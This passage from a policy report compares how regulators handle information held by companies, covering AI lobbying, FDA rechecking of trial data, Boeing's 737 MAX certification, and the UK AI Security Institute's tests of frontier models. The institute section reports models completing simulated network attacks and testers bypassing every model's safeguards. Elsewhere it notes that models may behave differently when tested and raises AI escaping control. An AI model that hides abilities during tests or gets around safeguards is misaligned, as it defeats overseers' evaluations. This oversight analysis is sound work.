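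Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not show causes or effects on regulation. They still conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency, which goes well beyond what the articles can support. Their recommendations depend less on the count. They want a clear separation of public and private interests, binding rules for contacts between government and industry, and conflict-of-interest declarations from people involved in regulation. They also want more support for investigative journalism, independent audits and public campaigns.

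### Did pressure from companies change a rule?

Neither study shows that companies' influence changed the rules. The closest evidence concerns the EU's AI Act. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies had tried to widen the exemption for open-source models and raise the computing threshold for advanced ones. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who joined the French developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

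To show that this lobbying changed the law, a researcher would have to compare successive drafts, match the changes to what Mistral asked for, and rule out other explanations, such as France wanting to protect a French company anyway. Birhane and colleagues also say that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI grew weaker at each stage. Researchers can at least test that claim against the published drafts.

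Even a documented response to a company's comment may be weak evidence that the company influenced a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Love of 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment. According to Love, agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court.

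### Lobbying and election spending in 2025 and 2026

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics, lists what six companies spent on federal lobbying between April and June 2026:

| Company | Federal lobbying, second quarter of 2026 |
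|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

The total is almost $19 million in three months, compared with the US testing center's $11 million for a year. Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

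These totals cover everything a company lobbies about, and AI safety may be a small part of that for the larger companies. The lobbying also may not all seek weaker rules. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the subjects it lobbied on.

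Companies and their investors have also paid for election campaigns, largely through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Sledge (2026) analyzed their spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) gives the main figures from that analysis. Leading the Future and Public First, the two biggest networks of super PACs focused on AI, together put $50.7 million into the 2026 primaries. An OpenAI executive and investors in the company supplied much of Leading the Future's money.

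Of the $50.7 million, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature. He lost his primary in June, though the spending may not have caused his loss. Leading the Future spent much less on the general election, $7.4 million by October 26.

Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in the general election lost, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The two networks were thus not on the same side, so their combined spending does not measure opposition to regulation. But a legislator who saw what happened to Bores might hesitate before writing a similar bill, and that hesitation would not show up in election results or lobbying records.

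### Regulators need some of what companies know

Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as desirable because companies give regulators technical expertise and information about their internal workings. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime. The former officials offered both helpful information and points that suited the company.

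Tran and colleagues tested how much evidence companies supply by examining 2,664 public comments on 40 potential US rules and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and legal sources. They found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies overwhelm an agency with information.

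This is a useful check on the claim that companies bring the most knowledge, but it counts only citations. Regulators most lack unpublished information, such as a developer's internal test results. The study also left out reports attached to comments, where some of the flood of paper Wagner describes would appear, and it could not cover private meetings. The case for industry input is strongest for facts that only the company has, but a regulator with the power to demand those facts doesn't have to get them from lobbyists.

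### Capture as an argument against regulation

People who oppose AI regulation also warn about regulatory capture. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, applies the "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI. In the original story, Baptists want to ban alcohol on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because a ban is good for business. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, whose sincere campaign could serve companies that would profit from the rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a central regulator would attract other interest groups, such as licensed professionals, who might lobby for a rule that one of them must review an AI system's work.

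Wei and colleagues question whether companies are sincere in some of these warnings. One of their examples is Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that submitted evidence to a House of Lords inquiry in 2023 and announced the same year that it would fund candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy". They also cite Adler's study of Boston's ride-for-hire industry, where talk of capture helped legitimize deregulation.

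A warning about regulatory capture may be correct even if the person giving it stands to gain. But the danger of capture is not by itself a reason to prefer no regulation, because companies strong enough to capture a regulator may also be strong enough to stop one from being created. It is a better argument against a particular design, such as a licensing board whose members come from the largest developers.

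### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), which Longterm Wiki summarizes, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture because the field is technically complex, the stakes are high and a few companies hold most of the power. Rules written for safety could entrench those companies and harm smaller developers and the public. Metcalf also argues that existing proposals for preventing this are inadequate.

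Banking offers some support. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which favors well-designed regulation, reports that the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the sector's costs by over $50 billion a year. Small banks bore a disproportionate share, and many stopped offering some kinds of loan.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) replies that rules about documentation and risk assessment are much lighter than rules about what a company may build, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do much of what such rules would require. This is a good answer to the complaint that the rules would burden large developers, but it also partly supports Metcalf's argument. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into law because competitors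 would then have to pay to match them.

A stronger reply is to exempt small developers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) recommends requirements that rise with a model's capability, along with free compliance tools and grants for academic and nonprofit developers. The computing thresholds in EU and California law already work roughly this way. For models above those thresholds, an audit is a minor expense. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that worries about regulatory barriers don't apply to billion-dollar training runs, and a basic audit would add 0.06 percent to the cost of such a run, based on Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate of $600,000. Entrenchment is a more serious risk if the law requires the deeper audits that take several years, or makes new companies wait for approval while established ones keep selling.

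## Drugs and aircraft: rechecking a company's data or relying on its engineers

Makers of drugs and airliners in the United States already need a government agency's approval before they can sell a new product. In both industries, the company knows far more about the product than the agency does. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles this by requiring the company's raw data and reanalyzing it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets the company's own engineers do much of the checking for the agency.

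| | FDA, new drugs | FAA, Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the testing? | The company runs the trials, and FDA staff recheck the data | Boeing ran most tests, and Boeing employees approved many results for the FAA |
| What may they see? | Records for each patient, and the trial sites | Boeing's employees saw the design work from inside; FAA staff mostly saw what Boeing submitted |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, and companies through compulsory fees | Taxpayers paid the FAA's staff; Boeing paid the employees who acted for the FAA |
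| Who can publish or block? | The FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs, minus trade secrets | Most of the documents stayed private until Congress investigated |
| Who appoints the people in charge? | The president, with the Senate's consent | The same for the head of the FAA; Boeing selected its own employees for the role |

### How the FDA rechecks a trial

The FDA does not test drugs itself. Its drug center judges full reports of studies that companies have run, as *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians, explains. The process goes roughly like this:

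1. Before a trial begins, the company sends the FDA its plan, including how many patients will take part and what will count as success. Reviewers can object, and they know later what the company promised to measure.
2. After the trials, the company applies for approval and submits data on each patient in a standard electronic format, covering visits, laboratory results and side effects. It adds the full case forms of patients who died or who left because of a side effect.
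3. The company also sends the files from which it calculated its results. An FDA statistician checks that these follow from the patient records and reruns the main analysis.
4. Reviewers try analyses that the company didn't choose, such as treating patients who dropped out as failures or leaving out one hospital.
5. Inspectors visit some of the trial sites and compare the data with patients' medical records.

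The fourth step can reverse a result. Suppose 100 patients take a drug, 20 quit because of side effects, and 48 of the remaining 80 improve. The company can report a success rate of 60 percent, against 50 percent for 100 patients who took a placebo and all stayed to the end. If the reviewer counts the patients who quit as failures, the drug's rate falls to 48 percent, below the placebo's. A reviewer who had only the company's two percentages could not make this correction.

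The FDA can also refer a difficult application to a committee of outside experts. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, found that the agency's decisions mostly match the committees' recommendations. When they differ, the agency has usually been more cautious.

This work takes many people. The FDA's drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). The paper's data cover 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008, or about 18 a year. The center therefore had over 130 employees in 2005 for each new drug approved in an average year. That ratio overstates the work per drug, because the same staff also handle generics, failed applications and drugs already on the market.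 For comparison, experts consulted by Stein and colleagues estimated that testing one AI model for serious risks takes about 3 to 33 person-years.

The government can also cut this capacity quickly. In April 2025, the FDA cut about 3,500 positions, and the division that answers questions about drug safety lost at least three-quarters of its staff, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, a cardiology paper. Officials said the cuts would spare drug reviewers, but the paper predicts slower reviews and weaker monitoring of drugs after approval.

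### Company fees and the review clock

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay a fee when they apply for approval, now more than $4 million for an application with clinical data. By the early 2020s, industry fees covered about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs.

A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it can't choose its reviewers, so paying gives it little influence over any single review. The industry as a whole has more influence, because Congress has to renew the fees every five years and the FDA negotiates its review targets with the industry before each renewal. An AI regulator funded by industry fees would have to decide who sets such targets.

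In return for the fees, companies got faster decisions. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA promises to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or within six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments. Carpenter and colleagues point out that missing these targets could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay for its staff. The agency faces a quick and certain penalty for deciding late, while the harm from a hasty decision may take years to appear.

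### Are drugs approved near the deadline less safe?

In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Zucker and Avorn, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They looked for serious safety problems after approval, such as a withdrawal for safety reasons or a "black box" warning, the strongest the FDA puts on a label. In their original figures, 14 percent of the near-deadline drugs had such a problem, compared with 3 percent of the others.

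FDA officials objected that the data contained errors. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings but replied that the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" itself. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 as 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others, or about 13 drugs against 11. If timing made no difference, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time, but with so few drugs, its size depends heavily on how researchers classify a handful of them.

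The 2012 paper by Carpenter and colleagues extended the work, beginning with evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to get approval in month six as in month four. The rate stayed high in month seven and then fell sharply. For drugs submitted before the deadlines existed, the rate did not peak at six months.

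The paper then compared what happened to 337 drugs after approval. Those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The analysis adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that deadlines do the most harm to the last steps of a review, such as agreeing on the label and a plan for managing risks.

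A drug with worrying data might take until the deadline to review and cause safety problems later, however much time the reviewers had. In their reply, *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 paper left out obvious factors of this kind and that its data contained clear errors. Using their own cleaned data and added factors, they found that the link between deadlines and safety was neither robust nor statistically significant. Two of the three had signed the FDA's letter against the 2008 study, and Carpenter was defending his own work, so neither side is neutral.

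Later research on a different kind of time pressure gives Carpenter some support. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that about 20 percent of drug approvals come in December, in a surge before the holidays, compared with the 8 percent expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. The drugs approved in these surges had more adverse effects. The difficulty of the drugs is a less plausible explanation here, since hard cases are not obviously more likely to end in December.

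It seems safe to conclude that deadlines affect when officials decide. They probably also make some decisions worse, though this is disputed. Regulators should still use fixed review periods, because patients also suffer when a good drug arrives a year late, but they should design them carefully. The review period should start only when the regulator has everything it asked for, and it should pause while the company prepares an answer. The FDA already has some of this flexibility and can add three months when a company sends major new data during a review.

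The default outcome when time runs out matters even more. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market. If a regulator only gets access to an AI model for a fixed period before release, such as 30 days, the developer may be free to release it on day 31. A tester who finds something alarming on day 28 then has to persuade the developer to wait, and the developer benefits from answering questions slowly.

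### How Boeing employees came to act for the FAA

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position on the wing, which made the aircraft harder to control in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018, a faulty reading triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. In March 2019, a faulty reading also triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and that aircraft crashed too. The two crashes killed 346 people.

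The FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking. Federal law lets the agency delegate tests, inspections and approvals to qualified people outside the government. Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA had authorized a unit inside Boeing to decide whether parts of the design met the rules. Its members were supposed to represent the FAA when they made those decisions. A few dozen people in an FAA office near Seattle oversaw more than 1,000 of these delegates.

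That office also had to certify whatever the agency had not delegated. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that the office may have had too few people for both jobs, and that some of its engineers knew little about key technical aspects of the aircraft. The FAA had commissioned the review from experts at NASA, the FAA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities.

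Delegation is common in aviation worldwide because it gives regulators expertise they don't have to hire. The panel did not consider even extensive delegation unsafe in itself, so long as the regulator stays closely involved. For the 737 MAX, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for checking it were adequate.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported that Republicans on the committee called it "partisan". Much of it is based on Boeing's own emails and meeting notes.

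| Date | Inside Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took over 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic" | Investigators found no evidence that any of the four delegates who knew had told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid more certification work and pilot training; a delegate agreed | Investigators found no evidence that the delegate had passed this on |
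| March 2016 | Managers approved a stronger MCAS that also worked at low speed; hours later, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The FAA agreed to the removal; the officials responsible learned of the redesign only after the first crash |
| 2016 | A delegate raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The delegate did not tell the FAA |
| 2017–2018 | Boeing delivered aircraft knowing that an alert for conflicting sensor readings did not work | A delegate who knew took no action to tell the FAA |

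The two concerns that the delegate raised in 2016 were central to both crashes. In 2015, a delegate had also asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS, but Boeing still delivered the aircraft with MCAS dependent on one sensor. The delegates had information the public needed, but it went to Boeing's managers instead of the FAA.

Boeing and the delegates did not always break a rule when they withheld information. Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, for example, and the investigators considered this a strong argument for creating such a duty. The Transportation Department's auditors found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* also reports that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments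 of MCAS until after the first crash.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had given the agency information about it in fragments, to groups that weren't in contact with each other. No single group could see how powerful the system had become. The panel thought that fully informed FAA engineers would probably have demanded a formal analysis, because MCAS used part of the tail in a new way. That analysis would probably have shown that this part could overpower the control surface pilots use to raise the nose.

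Boeing withheld some facts, and the FAA failed to put together others that it had. A duty to disclose would help with the withholding, but the FAA also needs experts of its own who can combine what its different offices receive. The panel found that the agency had very few specialists in how people and machines interact.

### Was the FAA captured?

The House investigators blamed "regulatory capture" for the FAA's weak oversight of Boeing. Their best evidence is that FAA managers several times overruled the agency's own technical experts at Boeing's request. One dispute was about lightning protection on a different aircraft, the 787. The FAA also accepted Boeing's argument that installing a modern system for alerting the crew to faults on the 737 MAX would be impractical and too expensive. Such systems have been common in newly certified designs since 1982.

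If the experts were right about safety, overruling them at a company's request fits Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture fairly well. The MCAS failure fits it less well, and much of what went wrong is better described as the regulator's dependence on Boeing. Boeing's 2013 plan shows that it intended to avoid scrutiny, but a company can conceal information from a scrupulous regulator too.

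In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the Boeing delegates who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The auditors concluded that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were independent enough of the company, as Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reported.

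In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49 percent of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43 percent thought it delegated too much to industry. The House investigators agreed that it delegated too much, while the international panel put more weight on staffing and communication. These explanations overlap, because an agency with few experts of its own has little choice but to delegate.

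### What Congress changed

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. The act:

- requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate a safety-critical function without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail
- requires the FAA's approval for each delegate whom a company selects
- protects direct communication between delegates and FAA staff, and sets fines for supervisors who interfere with a delegate's work
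- stops the FAA from delegating decisions on critical design features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will respond

Each provision addresses a failure in the MCAS case, but Boeing still pays the delegates. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized its unit in ways that made retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish delegates through salary decisions or by ranking them low when choosing whom to furlough. In 2021, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General had also doubted that the FAA's oversight could reliably identify future high-risk problems in the unit.

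The FAA has since used its power to take work back. After the crashes, its own inspectors took over the final safety check on each new 737 MAX. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency limited how many Boeing could build each month. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume some of the final checks, alternating weeks with the FAA. The FAA can take back work, or credibly threaten to, only because it kept enough inspectors to do the work itself.

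### Where the comparison with AI fails

Drug reviewers use a test that nearly everyone in the field accepts. They compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't, on an outcome the company named in advance. AI evaluation has no equivalent yet. A regulator that reran a developer's analysis of a test for dangerous abilities could confirm the arithmetic but not that the test measures the danger. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, which a drug can't do.

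Even established methods can be wrong, so an AI regulator shouldn't assume that a test is sound just because the industry has used it for years. FAA guidance, for example, commonly assumes that a pilot needs one second to notice a malfunction and three more to respond. In those four seconds, MCAS would move the tail by just over one degree, which Boeing expected pilots to overcome. The three-second figure dates from decades ago, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies behind the guidance, while NASA research on airline pilots had found much slower responses.

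Aircraft and drugs also change slowly. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in June 2012 and waited almost five years for approval, and an approved drug remains the same molecule while it is on sale. AI developers can change a model, its filters or the tools it can use within weeks, so an approval could be out of date before the regulator finishes writing it up.

When a design changes, the FAA rechecks the new parts and whatever they affect. The international panel found that this worked for separate changes but missed how they added up and interacted. Boeing also did not update some of its safety documents as MCAS became more powerful. This approach would be even harder to apply to AI, because further training can change a model's behavior on subjects that the new training data did not cover. The developer would have to report each substantial change, and the regulator would then need to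 repeat at least its most important tests.

AI regulators could still use raw data as the FDA does. Developers could file their test plans before running the tests, then hand over every transcript and the grading code. Regulators could regrade a sample and look for runs the developer left out. This would take far less computing power than repeating the tests, and it would catch a developer that ran 20 versions of a test and reported only the most reassuring one. Regulators would need to penalize developers for hiding runs, because a developer can repeat a test in private much more easily than a drug company can hide a trial with hundreds of patients.

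## The UK AI Security Institute: expert staff without legal powers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models with their developers' permission. Unlike the FDA, which can refuse to approve a drug if the company withholds its data, AISI cannot stop a release. But it has one of the largest groups of AI testers in any government, so it is a good case for studying how much a public body can achieve with expertise but no legal powers.

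### Building the team

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up AISI in November 2023, the month Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. AISI is part of the government's science department and, by its own account, receives £66 million a year in public money. That is about eight times the budget of the US testing center, according to an Associated Press calculation in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). AISI also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, but other researchers use the same national machines, so the figure is a poor guide to how much computing AISI gets.

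The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported over 30 technical staff in an early description of itself and now reports more than 100, which is still not many for the work. If 100 people did nothing but test models, they would supply 1,200 person-months a year. Seth and Sankarapu count over 30 models in 2024 and 2025, or about 15 a year, which leaves at most 80 person-months for each. The real figure must be well below 80, because AISI's staff also do research on making AI systems behave as intended and on controlling those that don't. The experts whom Stein and colleagues consulted thought a full set of tests for serious risks would take 40 to 400 person-months.

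In 2025, AISI advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, including an allowance on top of the normal civil service salary. The top of that range is close to the US federal pay ceiling and about a fifth of what Thomas thinks a high-quality AI engineer earns. AISI has still hired senior people from the industry. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, was AISI's chief technology officer and became its vice-chair in September 2026. Other leaders came from government, including Adam Beaumont, a former interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

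AISI advertises where its staff came from but not where they go next. If many of them join the companies they tested, the public has no easy way to find out. Figures on where staff go would cost almost nothing to publish, and they would help show whether AISI's testers treat the job as a step toward working for a developer.

Ministers have the final say over who runs AISI. It has an outside chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and an advisory board that includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but it remains part of a government department. A minister who disliked its findings could replace its directors or cut its budget without asking Parliament to change a law.

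### How a pre-release test works

AISI arranges access with each developer. It looks for models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. In its first year, it used the amount of computing power used in training as a rough guide for identifying them. AISI admitted that this method could miss other dangerous systems.

The tests cover help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, the model's ability to act on its own, its effects on people and society, and the strength of its safeguards. Testers begin with a particular route to harm. For example, if they are worried about beginners, they write requests as a beginner would, sometimes copying them from recorded conversations. A second AI model grades many of the answers using marking schemes from specialists, and AISI compares its grades with those of human experts. Testers keep the tasks they use to develop ways of drawing out a model's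 abilities separate from the tasks they score, because tuning their methods to the scored tasks could lead them to overestimate what the model can do.

There is rarely time to run everything before a release, so AISI planned three tiers of testing:

- **Light:** automated tests across many areas, which take a few days to run and one to two weeks including checks and a report
- **Standard:** one to two weeks of tests that include new attack methods and some work by human experts, if the light tests suggest a worrying increase in ability
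- **Elevated:** several weeks of intensive expert testing, possibly with studies of how much the model helps real people, if the model is much more capable than earlier ones or the standard tests find something alarming

This saves effort, but a dangerous ability that the quick tests miss will never trigger the slower ones. AISI called that an open scientific question. Developers also don't always give testers enough time for all the tiers. Charnock and colleagues say outside evaluators had a week or less for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, a tester could run the light tests and perhaps begin the standard ones.

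The developer gets feedback, including which attacks got past its safeguards, so that it can fix the weaknesses before release. British officials and allied governments learn what the model can do. The public gets less information, since AISI publishes detailed results for only some models. AISI has also released Inspect, its testing software, so that other researchers can build on its methods.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview as dangerous as Anthropic said?

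When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it gave the model only to selected organizations, citing a leap in hacking ability. A company has commercial reasons to describe its product as extraordinarily powerful, and outsiders disagreed about how seriously to take the warning. AISI had early access to the model. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's account, *that mythos moment what really happened and why it matters*, points out that AISI had also run the same kinds of hacking tests since 2023. AISI could therefore compare Mythos fairly with earlier models.

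AISI used two kinds of test. A "capture the flag" challenge tests one skill at a time by having the model break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. A "cyber range" is a simulated computer network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. The table includes later results on the same ranges and on a harder one.

| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert capture-the-flag challenges | Mythos Preview, April | 73% success |
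| The Last Ones: a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 steps on average |
| | Mythos Preview, April | 22 steps on average; finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| | Mythos Preview, newer version, May | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower: an attack on industrial equipment | Mythos Preview, April | Not finished |
| | Mythos Preview, newer version, May | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
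| Zero Energy: a better defended network | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never finished |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Finished in 12 of 12 runs |

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) April results, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, support Anthropic's claim that the model was a clear advance. No model had completed any of the expert challenges before April 2025, and no earlier model had finished The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos was still improving when it reached that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

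AISI also reported that its simulated networks had no defenders and that the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside the network, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It did not treat the model's failure on Cooling Tower as reassuring, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial part of the network.

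The caution about Cooling Tower soon proved sensible. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of the model finished that range too in May. The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones is weaker evidence of improvement. With only 10 attempts each time, a gain that large would appear by chance almost one time in five even if the model hadn't changed. Either way, the April report's picture of the model was out of date within about a month.

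Mythos's success on The Last Ones is also only weak evidence that it can find unknown flaws in well-tested software, because AISI had planted a route through that network. AISI planned to track separately how well AI finds flaws in real systems. Its April tests support Anthropic's warning about a leap in the ability to carry out attacks, but they don't establish how well Mythos finds new ways in.

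### Later tests of hacking and safeguards

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that protects British networks. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route in. On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, using attack paths AISI had not intended. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 imply, with 95 percent confidence, that the model's true success rate on this network is at least 78 percent.

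OpenAI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results measure the models' underlying ability rather than what a customer could make them do. The results are consistent with OpenAI's own rating of its Astra model's hacking ability as "critical". A test that a model passes every time cannot show whether the next model is better, so AISI now needs a harder range, only eight months after a model first finished The Last Ones.

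In both cases AISI mostly confirmed a developer's statement that its own model was dangerous. That is useful to governments but takes little independence, since the developer had already said so and may even welcome the publicity. Tests of safeguards are more likely to produce results that a company dislikes. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. For biological misuse, this took them about 10 minutes with one model and more than 7 hours with another released six months later.

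Those figures support a developer's claim that its safeguards have improved, but contradict any claim that they can't be broken. Even 7 hours of expert work is little obstacle to a determined group.

### What happens when access is voluntary

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI. Anthropic said that only a set of US organizations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and other companies.

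Two weeks later, on September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this was because "they're American companies" and that it had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had tested OpenAI's Astra in the week of its release earlier that month, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or US testers had finished with Astra first.

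After the first episode, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that some people in Britain feared only Washington would review frontier models. But by October 11 the Trump administration had dropped its request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. If he meant the September releases, AISI was testing them almost three weeks after customers had started to use them.

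AISI lost access because a foreign government asked two companies to withhold it, and AISI could not compel them to provide it. Britain's AI policy had not changed during those weeks, and nothing suggests that AISI had offended the developers. The request came shortly after the US government's summer restrictions on Anthropic's models, which had already made other countries nervous about being cut off.

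Developers' influence over what AISI publishes is harder to document. A developer could have influence without a formal veto, because it can decline the next test. AISI's description of its organization has no rule on whether a developer may see a report in advance, remove trade secrets or ask for a delay. Some removals are reasonable, since a report on how to break a safeguard could help attackers. But without a published rule, readers can't tell whether a detail is missing for security reasons or because it would embarrass the company. They also can't tell why AISI published detailed results for one model and not another.

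### Will Britain make testing compulsory?

The government has left open the possibility of legislation. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), but the measures announced there in October were narrower. Ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities, to protect those services from AI systems that escape human control. They would also look at how companies could report serious incidents and near misses, and they promised support for "AI verification", or ways to check claims about how a developer built and tested a system. None of these measures would give AISI the right to demand a model. Narayan told developers who couldn't control the risks "do not release the system", but current law doesn't require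 them to comply.

Members of Parliament have proposed stronger measures. In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel sponsored a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that would ban developing superintelligent AI in Britain and make the government monitor possible precursors. Bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's support, and a ban in Britain would do little about companies that train their models in the United States.

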